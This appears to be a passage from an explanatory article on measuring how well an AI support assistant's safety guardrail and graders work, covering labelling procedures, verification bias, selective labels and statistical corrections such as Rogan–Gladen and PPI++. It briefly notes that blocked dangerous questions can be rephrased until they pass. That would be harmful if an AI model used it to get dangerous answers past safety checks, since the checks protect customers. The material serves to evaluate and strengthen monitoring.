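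OpenAI used the clinicians' ratings to compare models, and found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from its new model than from GPT-4o. Such a comparison can still be valid when clinicians disagree a good deal, if the same standards apply to both models. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response. If they did, their expectations could have influenced the ratings.

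Language models that label responses in place of people also disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues had five models label the same responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Every pair disagreed on 10–20% of the responses, including pairs from the same model family.

### Reviewer error and unclear policies

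Suppose two reviewers disagree about the battery reply. One labels it "harmless" because she skimmed it and missed the sentence about prising open the casing. More time or better training could prevent this kind of mistake. But suppose she read every word and still chose "harmless" because she doesn't think the policy's ban on "dangerous repair advice" covers a step printed in the manufacturer's own manual. More training won't help in that case, because the policy is unclear on this point and needs to be rewritten.

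Oesterling and colleagues found both problems in a public dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. Raters were supposed to judge only the model's response, but some misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the model had answered safely. Other raters objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labeled such replies safe in the reference labels, but the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was good enough.

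The paper also attributes some disagreement to people's different values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the model responded kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Clearer wording could make the labels consistent, but the operator would have to choose which group's view to follow. A majority vote settles that choice without anyone noticing, and also hides careless mistakes and gaps in the policy.

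Reddit has tried to measure how many disagreements come from the rules. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) examined 6,760 cases in which a moderation model and a human moderator disagreed. A second language model judged whether Reddit's rules could support the moderation model's decision. It found a basis in the rules for 80.6% of these decisions and classified the other 19.4% as errors.

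The 80.6% is probably too high, because a decision counted as supported if the rules were ambiguous but could reasonably allow it, and because one language model was judging another. The paper argues that the second model wasn't just favouring the first, because it found most of the disputed decisions defensible. But a biased judge would have produced the same result. The second model's judgements had a correlation of 0.66 with those of 121 people, but on only 30 cases.

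Their experiment with the wording of the rules is more convincing. They had the same model judge 37,286 decisions from one large Reddit community against three versions of the community's rules. With only the rules' titles, the model classified 18.2% of cases as ones that could reasonably be decided either way. Adding short descriptions reduced this to 8.8%, and the full text with exceptions and examples reduced it to 7.4%. Since only the wording had changed, much of the apparent ambiguity must have come from using the titles alone. Most of the improvement came from the short descriptions, which suggests that even a few sentences under each heading of the retailer's policy would be worth writing.

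Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label either. In about 6% of the Reddit cases, the moderation model and the human moderator reached the same decision, but the second model found no support for it in the rules.

### A procedure for reference labels

The retailer can't remove all these errors, but it can design its review so that fewer get through and the rest are easier to find.

Labeling should start with a written policy that has a version number, examples and exceptions. The policy should cover how to treat the cases reviewers are bound to meet, including mixed requests and replies that change the subject. It should also require reviewers to judge separately whether the customer's request was harmful and whether the assistant's reply was, so that they don't judge only the request when the retailer needs a label for the reply.

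Reviewers need the full conversation up to the reply they are labelling. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) labels each reply in relation to the message before it, because the same words can support someone with a minor worry and harm someone in acute danger. "Try to get some sleep" is good advice for a tired customer but dangerous for one who has just taken an overdose. To label an agent's actions, reviewers also need the state of whatever it was acting on, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

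The review should be blind, so that reviewers don't see the guardrail's decision, the grader's label or each other's answers. The retailer has to show them the model's original reply even when the customer received a stock message, because the stock message would reveal the block. It should also mix blocked and passed responses in each batch, or reviewers will soon work out which kind they are reading.

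Two people should label each response independently. When harm is rare, even one careful reviewer can produce more wrong "harmful" labels than right ones. About 4 responses are harmful in a random sample of 10,000 that the support assistant passed. If a reviewer mislabels 0.5% of the harmless ones, that adds about 50 false "harmful" labels, and the measured passed-harm rate would be more than ten times too high. If two reviewers make such mistakes independently, both would mislabel the same harmless response less than once in 10,000.

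The two reviewers would disagree on about 100 responses, and a third person with relevant expertise should settle these. The same person should check every response that both reviewers labelled "harmful", since there will be only a handful. The expert should also read a sample of the responses that both labelled "harmless", because the reviewers can share a blind spot. For example, it's possible that neither knows about lithium cells.

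When labelers disagree, someone has to reread the response, not just pick the more common label. Gao had two people label 80 harmful responses to which he had added harmless text, such as an opening sentence that refused the request. They agreed on 75. All five disputed responses turned out to be harmful, and in two of them the opening refusal had misled the person who labeled the response not harmful.

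Disagreements also help improve the policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed on 31 posts in a random set. They resolved 21 of these through discussion, which led to clearer guidelines, and a third person decided the other 10. If the retailer changes its policy partway through a review, it should relabel the earlier responses that the change affects, so that all the labels follow the same version.

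Reviewers need an "undecided" label for cases they can't resolve. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, warn that forcing panels of doctors to give yes-or-no verdicts can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark of how models moderate images with text, includes cases labeled "underdetermined" because the rules don't lead to a single outcome. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) lets raters select every answer they find reasonable, which preserves information that a forced choice loses.

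The retailer should record why a case is undecided, because the policy's owner needs to see cases the policy doesn't settle, whereas a customer's photograph that the reviewer couldn't open is a fault in the log. The retailer should also count undecided cases separately from harmless ones. If reviewers label 4 of 10,000 responses "harmful" and 6 "undecided", the share of harmful responses in that sample is between 0.04% and 0.10%, depending on how many of the undecided ones are harmful.

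## What blocking hides from the log

Reviewers can label only responses that exist and that somebody shows them, and both conditions depend partly on what the guardrail decided.

If the input check blocks a request, the model never runs, so the log contains the request but no response. Reviewers can't tell whether the model would have refused, answered safely or given dangerous advice. If the output check blocks a response, reviewers can read it, but they can't learn whether it would have led to an injury or a follow-up question, because the customer never saw it. If an exchange passes both checks, the customer may act on the answer, but staff will probably never read it.

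D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem that the data for judging a decision system come from the same system people want to improve. Medical researchers and economists have studied this problem for decades, and their corrections work only under particular assumptions.

### Verification bias

If staff review only the blocked responses, the guardrail appears to miss nothing, and adding customer reports barely corrects this. Suppose customers report 100 of the responses that passed, and reviewers find 20 of them harmful. The retailer now knows of 1,620 harmful responses. The guardrail blocked 1,600 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 98.8%. The true figure is 80%, because another 380 harmful responses passed unreported.

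If customers became less willing to complain and reported only 10 harmful responses, the apparent sensitivity would rise to 99.4%.

In medicine, this error is called verification bias. The definitive test for a disease is often expensive or invasive, so doctors give it mainly to patients whose first test was positive. For example, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA exceeds a threshold. They therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

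Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain. All of them had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound test for coronary artery disease, but only 78 had the definitive test.

| | First test positive | First test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 80 | 407 |
| Had the definitive test | 50 | 28 |
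| Had the disease, among those 78 | 43 | 15 |

Among the 78 patients, the first test caught 43 of 58 cases, a sensitivity of 74%. The correction applies the disease rate among these patients in each column to every patient in that column. The rate was 43 of 50 for positive patients and 15 of 28 for negative patients, which gives estimates of about 69 cases among all 80 positive patients and 218 among all 407 negative patients. By this estimate, the first test caught about 69 of 287 cases, a sensitivity of 24%.

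This correction assumes that, among patients with the same first result, those who had the definitive test are representative of those who didn't. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It is doubtful here, since doctors probably sent those 28 patients for the definitive test because something else about them suggested disease. If so, fewer than 218 of the negative patients were ill, and 24% is too low.

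Alonzo describes a method by Kosinski and Barnhart that doesn't need the assumption and instead tries every possible combination of missing results. For these patients, it gives a sensitivity anywhere from 10% to 83%. It also shows that the uncorrected sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 65% can't both be right, whatever the missing results were.

The retailer would get an absurd answer if it applied the correction to its customer reports. Since 20 of the 100 reported responses were harmful, the correction would put misses at 20% of all 993,410 passed responses, or 198,682, and sensitivity at 0.8%. Customers report responses that seem wrong, so reported responses are not a representative sample of passed responses.

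The retailer can make the assumption true by choosing passed responses for review at random. This is easier for the retailer than for the hospital, because reading a stored reply is neither invasive nor risky for the customer. But the correction can still fail when misses are rare, as simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* showed. More than a third of random samples of 2,500 passed responses would contain no harmful ones, and those samples would give a corrected sensitivity of 100%.

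Precision is easier to estimate. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the estimated share of positive results that are correct is unbiased if only the test result determines who gets the definitive test. The retailer's 24% precision is therefore sound if staff read all the blocks or a random sample of them, but not if they read only the blocks that customers appealed.

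### Selective labels

Bail decisions create a similar gap in the data. Courts record whether released defendants miss their court dates, but nobody can find out whether defendants kept in jail would have missed theirs. Lakkaraju and co-authors named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Lenders face the same difficulty because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

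The medical correction doesn't work well for bail because judges use information missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Two defendants may look identical in the records even though the one the judge released was less risky. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

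Lakkaraju and co-authors' solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. To test an algorithm, researchers take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and remove the 10 whom the algorithm considers riskiest. They then compare how many of the remaining 80 offended with how many of the strict judge's 80 did, and they know every outcome because all of these defendants were released.

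Contraction requires judges to differ in leniency and to receive cases more or less at random, so that their defendants are comparable. It also can't evaluate a policy that releases more than 90% of defendants, because nobody knows what the 10 defendants the lenient judge jailed would have done if released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) also relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In its simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by up to 42.0% without increasing crime. The algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, so these estimates depend on how well the method deals with those people's missing outcomes.

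Recovering the missing outcomes exactly takes stronger assumptions. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2023) assume that defendants are assigned to judges at random, that judges differ, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. Defendants with the same records may still differ in hidden ways, but how risky they are must be unrelated to how much the choice of judge affects their release. This could fail if judges all agree about the most dangerous defendants and disagree only about the others. Chen and colleagues consider these conditions overly strong, so they also calculate ranges.

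*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the requirement that everyone have some chance of release is rarely reasonable, because some cases are so clear to human decision-makers that they never receive a label.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) examines a rule requiring most New York City bail judges to release as many defendants as the most lenient 10% do. The stricter judges might comply by releasing only people whom no judge had released before. The existing data don't show how those people would behave, so their misconduct rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Kolesár and colleagues got a useful range only after assuming a limit on how often judges disagree. They based that limit on panels of judges who had ruled on the same cases.

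A guardrail's decision normally depends only on text and settings that the operator can log, so hidden factors are less of a worry than they are with a judge. But a judge might release one defendant and jail a similar one, which makes it possible to compare outcomes. The retailer's guardrail blocks every request that scores 0.70 or higher, so collecting more weeks of data won't add any that got through for comparison.

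### Retraining on past decisions

These gaps can grow if the retailer retrains its guardrail on the log. Suppose it labels every blocked response harmful and every passed response harmless. The week's 400 misses then enter the training data as harmless. If 50 of them give dangerous battery advice, and the guardrail blocked no such advice, the new version will train on 50 examples that label this advice harmless and none that label it harmful. It may then give the next dangerous battery reply an even lower score.

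The 4,990 false alarms cause the opposite problem. If many of them are innocent questions about a shooting game, the new version will learn to block such questions more confidently. Staff can correct these labels by reviewing the blocks before retraining, but that won't correct the 400 misses.

The retailer won't see the damage if it tests the new version on the old guardrail's decisions, because that test only measures how well the two agree. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related problem in medicine, where doctors test some patients more than others, which systematically biases the labels used to train models.

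To break the cycle, the retailer needs to train on passed responses that reviewers have labelled, including some chosen at random. It should also keep automatic signals from changing the guardrail directly. In Uber's system, according to *Persona Guardrail*, such signals start an investigation but never modify the live policy by themselves. Uber also limits how many examples can come from one source, so that one persistent attacker can't dominate the data. It keeps messages from the same attack campaign together, in either the set engineers use to propose changes or the set they use to test them.

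An input block can outlast the reason for it. Perhaps the retailer blocked all questions about lithium batteries because an early model answered them badly. A newer model might answer them well, but the log would contain no answers to show it.

Customers may also rephrase a blocked question and try again, which changes what the log contains. If the question was innocent, the false alarm only delayed the customer by a minute, but if it was dangerous, the log may contain a correct block followed by a pass that delivered the same dangerous answer. An analyst has to read the two entries together to tell these cases apart.

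Other customers may stop using the assistant. If 500 customers who account for 1,500 false alarms a week leave, the block rate falls from 0.659% to about 0.51%, even though the guardrail is no better and the retailer has lost the customers it served worst. Customers who stay may decide that complaining is pointless, and each harmful reply they don't report slightly raises the guardrail's apparent sensitivity.

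### Finding out what would have happened

The retailer can recover some of the missing information by changing what it runs, stores or reviews.

Shadow mode is a relatively safe way to test a new check, because the current guardrail still protects customers. Suppose that in one week a new check flags 300 responses that the current guardrail passed, and reviewers find that 120 of them are harmful. The current guardrail then missed at least 120 harmful responses that week. The true total could be much higher, because the new check may have missed harmful responses too. If it missed another 280, the total would be 400.

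An output check in shadow mode can't score answers to requests that the live input check rejected, because those answers don't exist. The trial also doesn't measure how customers would react to the new check's blocks. The main drawbacks are extra computing and any harm that the new check could have prevented during the trial. If the operator has no guardrail yet, customers are unprotected while the check runs in shadow mode, so the trial should be short or use recorded traffic.

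When the input check blocks a request, the retailer can still generate a completion and show it only to reviewers, while the customer gets the usual stock message. If the check rejects 5,000 requests a week, for example, the retailer could do this for a random 500.

| What the model does | In the sample | Estimate for all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 350 | 3,500 |
| Answers safely | 120 | 1,200 |
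| Gives a harmful answer | 30 | 300 |

If the output guardrail caught 80% of the 300 harmful answers, only about 60 would have reached customers. The input check therefore prevents about 60 harmful deliveries a week and denies customers about 1,200 safe answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the 60 would have been. The retailer couldn't weigh this trade-off with only a count of 5,000 blocks.

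Each withheld answer requires a model call and some reviewing time. The retailer also has to store dangerous text securely and make sure its privacy terms allow this use of a rejected request. If the model is an agent, the retailer must disable its tools or replace them with simulated ones, because a refund the agent issues is real even if the customer never sees the message about it. The results are approximate, because the model's answers vary and the retailer can't tell from a single withheld reply where the conversation would have gone next.

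For responses that the model did generate, the retailer can review a random sample of both passes and blocks. This reveals misses and false alarms without changing what any customer receives. The main drawback is the staff time, since misses are so rare that reviewers must read many passes to find one.

None of these methods shows what customers would have done with a blocked response. To learn that, the retailer could deliver a random share of the responses it would otherwise block for minor problems, such as mild swearing, and compare complaints from those customers with complaints from customers who got the stock message. It could instead apply a higher blocking threshold to a random tenth of traffic, which would be like adding a more lenient judge.

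This is the riskiest remedy, because the retailer would knowingly deliver text that its own check had flagged. If the retailer only wants to know whether the blocks were correct, reviewers can read the blocked text without delivering it.

Random release is unacceptable when a mistake could cause serious or irreversible harm, as with self-harm, weapons, sexual content involving children or dangerous repair advice. It is also unacceptable when it would disclose another person's data or allow an agent action that staff can't undo. The retailer also shouldn't release a response that the law or a contract requires it to block, or experiment on people it has reason to think are children or in crisis.

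Even with these exclusions, the person or system that decides which blocks are low-severity will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 4,000 of the week's blocks count as low-severity and the retailer releases 1 in 100 of them, or 40 a week. If 1% of those are in fact dangerous, the retailer will deliver about 20 dangerous replies a year. A person should therefore read each reply before its release, which means delivering it late or choosing a product where a delay doesn't matter.

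### Weighting the reviewed responses

Like YouTube, the retailer can sample some groups more heavily than others, such as blocks and passes that scored close to the threshold, then correct for the difference using the probabilities in its records. The method, inverse probability weighting, counts each harmful response that reviewers find as 1/π responses, where π is the probability that it would be selected for review:

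estimated harmful responses = sum of 1/π over the harmful responses found

The table applies this to one week, assuming that each sample contains exactly the expected number of harmful responses.

| Group | Responses | Chance of review | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 6,590 | 1 in 10 | 659 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Passed, score 0.50 or higher | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
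| Passed, score below 0.50 | 983,410 | 1 in 100 | 9,834 | 3 | 300 |

Without weights, the guardrail appears to have blocked 160 of 173 harmful responses, a sensitivity of 92%. With weights, the estimate is 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%, which is correct. Each of the three harmful responses in the bottom row represents 100 responses, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate noticeably.

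If the chance of review also depends on a grader's label, the weights have to account for that label. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* covers a similar case in medicine, where the results of three screening tests together determine who gets the definitive test.

The retailer can't weight customer reports in this way, because it doesn't know how likely a customer was to report a given reply. In the example, customers reported 20 of 400 harmful passes, or 1 in 20, but the retailer would need to know about all 400 to calculate that rate. It could try to predict the probability of a report from the length of the conversation or the type of product, but a poor prediction would give a wrong estimate.

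Alonzo describes a "doubly robust" method for when the sampling probabilities have to be estimated. It combines a model of which cases get checked with a model of which cases are positive, and gives a sound estimate in large samples if either model is right. A retailer that sets the sampling probabilities itself already knows the first model, as long as its software follows them.

Weighting fails for any group with no chance of review, because 1/π is then undefined. Suppose the retailer stops reviewing passed responses that scored below 0.50 because it considers them almost certainly safe. The known harmful responses then come to 1,600 blocks and 100 misses, giving a sensitivity of 94%. But any number of the 983,410 unreviewed responses could be harmful, from none to all, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.2% to 94%.

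Collecting more data from the other groups doesn't narrow that range. The retailer is trying to measure the guardrail's accuracy, so it can't rely on the guardrail's scores to estimate how safe the low-scoring responses are. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) is subject to the same limit. It gives a single estimate only under the assumptions that selection depends on recorded information alone and that every kind of case has at least a fixed minimum chance of selection above zero.

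The same applies to requests that the input check rejects, unless the retailer generates withheld completions for some of them. The low-scoring passes are simpler to deal with, because the retailer can review a random 1 in 1,000 of them. This would mean reading about 983 responses a week and would allow an unbiased estimate, although a typical week's sample would contain no harmful responses.

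## Estimating the rate of harmful responses from a labelled sample

The support assistant delivers 993,410 responses a week, and 400 of them are harmful. To estimate the number of harmful responses, the retailer must have people label a sample. But these responses are so rare that most samples of an affordable size contain few or none.

### A random sample of passed responses

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 passed responses picked at random. If 0.04% of all passed responses are harmful, the chance that the reviewers find none is 0.9996^1000, or about 67%. If they find one, the estimated rate is 0.1%, or 993 harmful responses a week, which is two and a half times too high. A sample of this size can't produce an estimate near the true figure of about 400 a week, because the two lowest possible estimates are zero and 993.

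Reviewers who find no harmful responses should report the highest rate reasonably consistent with that result, rather than zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random responses are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 1,000 responses, the upper limit is 0.3%, or about 2,980 harmful responses a week. At any higher rate, fewer than 1 audit in 20 would find nothing.

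The rule works for any proportion. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their release gate, which caught none of 23 confirmed defects, and concluded that its sensitivity could be as high as 13%.

Larger samples help, but slowly.

| Responses reviewed | Harmful ones expected | Chance of finding none | Upper limit if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.3% (2,980 a week) |
| 3,000 | 1.2 | 30% | 0.1% (993 a week) |
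| 10,000 | 4.0 | 2% | 0.03% (298 a week) |

The last upper limit is below the true figure of 400, so a retailer that happened to find no harmful responses in a sample of 10,000 would publish a limit that is too low. A 95% limit is too low up to 1 time in 20.

The retailer wanted to announce that fewer than 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) of the responses customers see are harmful. By the rule of three, 6,000 reviews with no harmful response would support this. But at a harmful rate of 0.04%, a sample of 6,000 has about a 91% chance of containing at least one harmful response. The retailer would then need well over 100,000 reviews to show that the rate is below 0.05%, because the two rates are so close. About 10,000 reviews would support the weaker claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 if they contained the expected four harmful responses.

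The retailer could also spread the work over time by reviewing 1,000 responses a week for a quarter. It would then have 13,000 labels and would probably have found about five harmful responses. Finding five would put the rate between about 0.01% and 0.09%, but because this is an average for the quarter, it could hide a much higher rate in a single week.

These limits account only for random sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful responses, the upper limit after an audit of 1,000 responses that finds no harmful ones rises from 0.3% to about 0.38%. The limits also assume that the retailer samples each response independently. If it picks 200 conversations and reviews five responses from each, one bad conversation may supply several harmful responses, and the 1,000 labels carry less information than labels from 1,000 independently sampled responses.

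### Sampling by guardrail score

Reviewers can find more harmful responses by looking where they are more common. Suppose the 1% of passed responses with the highest guardrail scores contain 300 of the 400 harmful ones. The retailer reviews 1,000 responses from this top 1% and 3,000 from the rest, then weights each group's harmful rate by the group's size. The table shows a typical result.

| Group | Passed responses | Harmful | Reviewed | Found | Estimated harmful | 95% range |
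|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 1% | 9,934 | 300 | 1,000 | 30 | 298 | About 200 to 420 |
| Remaining 99% | 983,476 | 100 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 980 |

The estimate for the top group is good. In the low-scoring group, reviewers will find no harmful responses in about three audits out of four. When that happens, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 0.1%, and the group contains a very large number of responses. Adding the upper limits for the two groups gives a slightly cautious maximum of 1,400 harmful responses a week, about 70% of which comes from the low-scoring group.

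A simple random sample of 4,000 passed responses would usually contain one or two harmful ones. If it contained two, the estimate would be 497, with a range of about 60 to 1,790. Sampling by score gives the retailer much better evidence that at least 200 harmful responses are getting through, but the upper limit of its range is still more than three times the true number.

Moving reviewers from one group to the other doesn't solve this. To bring the low-scoring group's limit down to 300, they would have to read about 9,800 of its responses and find no harmful ones. The group contains 100 harmful responses, so the chance of that is only 37%.

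A better way to narrow the range is to group the responses by a measure that separates harmful from harmless ones more sharply than the guardrail's score does, such as the label from an unrelated grader. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) did something similar with 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force. A language model labelled the logs for signs of four problems, including homelessness. The researchers then reviewed 250 segments of text, with extra weight on those where the model had found evidence, and used the corrections to adjust the totals.

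The model labelled 9.7% of incidents as showing some evidence of homelessness, and the adjustment lowered this to 2.9%, with a 95% interval of 2.1% to 4.0%. The reviewers had rejected or downgraded 43 of the 50 "uncertain" homelessness labels they checked. The model tended to treat any mention of a person being away from home, such as a stay in a hotel or hospital, as a sign of homelessness.

The upper end of that interval is probably too low because it makes no allowance for missed cases. The reviewers checked 171 segments in which the model had found no evidence of homelessness, and agreed with it every time. Relins and Birks calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the 250 reviews, so none of the resamples contained a missed case either. By the rule of three, up to about 1.8% of no-evidence labels could be wrong, even on the generous assumption that the 171 were a random sample.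 Applied to the 2,687 incidents with no evidence, this rate would add about 47 cases and raise the upper limit from 4.0% to about 5.6%.

### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

The retailer also has a count that covers every response, its block rate of 0.659%. If it measures the guardrail's sensitivity and specificity on labelled responses, it can solve the block-rate equation for prevalence:

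prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. The flag rate is the share of items that a check flags, which for a guardrail is the block rate. The top line removes the false alarms, leaving 0.659% − 0.5% = 0.159%. Dividing by 0.795 then allows for the harmful responses the guardrail missed and gives the correct prevalence of 0.2% of all generated responses, including those the guardrail blocked. To estimate how many harmful responses reached customers, the retailer multiplies the number generated by the 20% that the guardrail misses, which gives 400.

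Small errors in specificity change the estimate a lot. If the retailer assumes a specificity of 99.4% rather than 99.5%, the estimate falls to 0.07%. If it assumes 99.6%, the estimate rises to 0.33%. This happens because false alarms make up three-quarters of all blocks, so a small error in their number has a large effect on the number of blocks left after subtracting them. Errors in sensitivity matter much less here. An assumed sensitivity of 70% gives a prevalence of 0.23%, and 90% gives 0.18%.

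To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the retailer needs about 19,000 reference labels on harmless responses. Even then, prevalence could be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.33%. Measuring specificity to within 0.01 points would take about 1.9 million labels, nearly two weeks of the assistant's entire output.

An easier way in this case is for reviewers to read all 6,590 blocked responses, which would show that 4,990 are harmless. Since almost all of the million responses are harmless, specificity must be very close to 99.5%. The other 1,600 blocks were correct, and dividing 1,600 by a sensitivity of 80% gives 2,000 harmful responses. The remaining uncertainty is about sensitivity, which the retailer can't learn from blocked responses.

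*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen formula for graders and adds a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in the flag rate and both error rates. It also shows how to divide a fixed number of labels between harmful and harmless responses. With the support assistant's figures, the paper's formula gives the lowest variance when about 88 harmless responses are labelled for every harmful one.

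Lee and colleagues' most useful result for an operator is about when to skip the correction. Suppose the retailer has labels for 10,000 randomly chosen responses. It could use them to measure the guardrail's error rates and correct the block rate, or it could ignore the guardrail and count the harmful responses among the 10,000. By the formulas in their paper, counting gives an estimate of 0.2% plus or minus about 0.09 percentage points. Correcting gives the same estimate with twice the margin of error, about 0.18 points.

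Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven language models they tried as graders was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a grader was accurate enough. This accuracy is harder to reach when harm is rare, because false alarms then outnumber correct flags.

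The resulting intervals can be wide. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the same formula, under the name "adjusted count", to estimate how often 17 language models endorsed authoritarian views in response to 1,000 realistic prompts about politics. Its intervals include uncertainty about the grader's error rates. For one model, the estimate was 1.0%, with an interval of 0.3% to 2.3%.

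The formula gives no useful estimate when the flag rate is zero. The numerator becomes specificity minus one, which can't be above zero, so the estimated prevalence is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their release gate, and argue that a reader given only a rate of zero can't put any limit on the true rate.

A flag rate of zero would be informative if other evidence showed that the check was still working. If its sensitivity were known to be 80%, no flags in a million responses would imply that at most about four were harmful. But the support assistant's guardrail should produce about 5,000 false alarms a week even if the model never writes anything harmful. A week without any blocks would therefore mean that the guardrail had stopped working or changed, so its old sensitivity no longer applied.

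The correction can be very large when the flag rate is low but not zero. Zhang and colleagues calculate a true defect rate of 29% to 56% for a check that flags 10% of conversations, using sensitivities of 18% to 22% and specificities of 95% to 100%. They present this only as an illustration, because they did not measure the specificity and the sensitivities are for recurring kinds of defect rather than single conversations.

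### Combining a grader with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the rate of harmful responses by taking the grader's flag rate in a large sample and subtracting the grader's average error, measured in a smaller random sample that people also label. It doesn't require separate figures for the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

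Suppose a grader labels 200,000 of the support assistant's responses, picked at random before any blocking, and flags 0.50% of them as harmful. People and the grader both label another 10,000. The grader flags 52 of these, and people confirm that 18 of the 52 are harmful. They also find 3 harmful responses that the grader missed.

| In the 10,000 labelled by both | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
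| Grader flagged | 18 | 34 | 52 |
| Grader did not flag | 3 | 9,945 | 9,948 |
| Total | 21 | 9,979 | 10,000 |

The grader's rate in this sample is 0.52% and the people's rate is 0.21%, so the grader overstates the rate by 0.31 percentage points. Subtracting this from 0.50% gives an estimate of 0.19%.

The uncertainty comes from both samples. If the large sample has n responses and the small one m, then

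variance = (variance of the grader's flags) / n + (variance of the grader's errors) / m

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.31%. About 94% of the variance comes from the second term, which depends on the grader's 37 mistakes in the 10,000. Having the grader label two million responses instead of 200,000 would therefore hardly narrow the interval, but more human labels or a grader that made fewer mistakes would.

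The retailer would get a narrower interval by ignoring the grader. People labelled 21 of 10,000 responses harmful, which alone gives an estimate of 0.21% with an interval of 0.12% to 0.30%. Plain prediction-powered inference is less precise here because it gives the grader's labels full weight, and this grader's false alarms add more noise than the extra 200,000 responses remove.

A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the grader only as much weight as it deserves. It starts from the people's rate and adjusts for the difference between the grader's flag rates in the two samples:

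estimate = people's rate + λ × (grader's rate in the large sample − grader's rate in the small sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The variance here is lowest when λ is about 0.33. The table compares the methods on the same data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels only | 0.21% | 0.12% to 0.30% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.19% | 0.04% to 0.33% |
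| Prediction-powered inference | 0.19% | 0.07% to 0.31% |
| PPI++ | 0.20% | 0.13% to 0.28% |

PPI++ gives the narrowest interval. With 10,000 human labels, it is about as narrow as the interval the retailer would get from 13,900 human labels alone. Avoiding about 3,900 reviews is worthwhile if each takes a few minutes, but people still have to do the other 10,000.

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the two kinds of correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026). They proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference never has a higher variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that the variances are equal only when the grader is perfect. They also showed that, in large samples with yes-or-no labels, no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++, provided the labelled responses are a random sample of all responses.

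In simulations with 2,000 items, of which people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10%, PPI++ typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than plain prediction-powered inference. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

One test used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred one model to another, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for the plain method and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which at the upper end rules out almost nothing. A simple count of the 41 to 49 human labels would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so the graders seem to have added little in this test. The graders were poor, with a sensitivity and specificity that added up to between 1.14 and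 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing.

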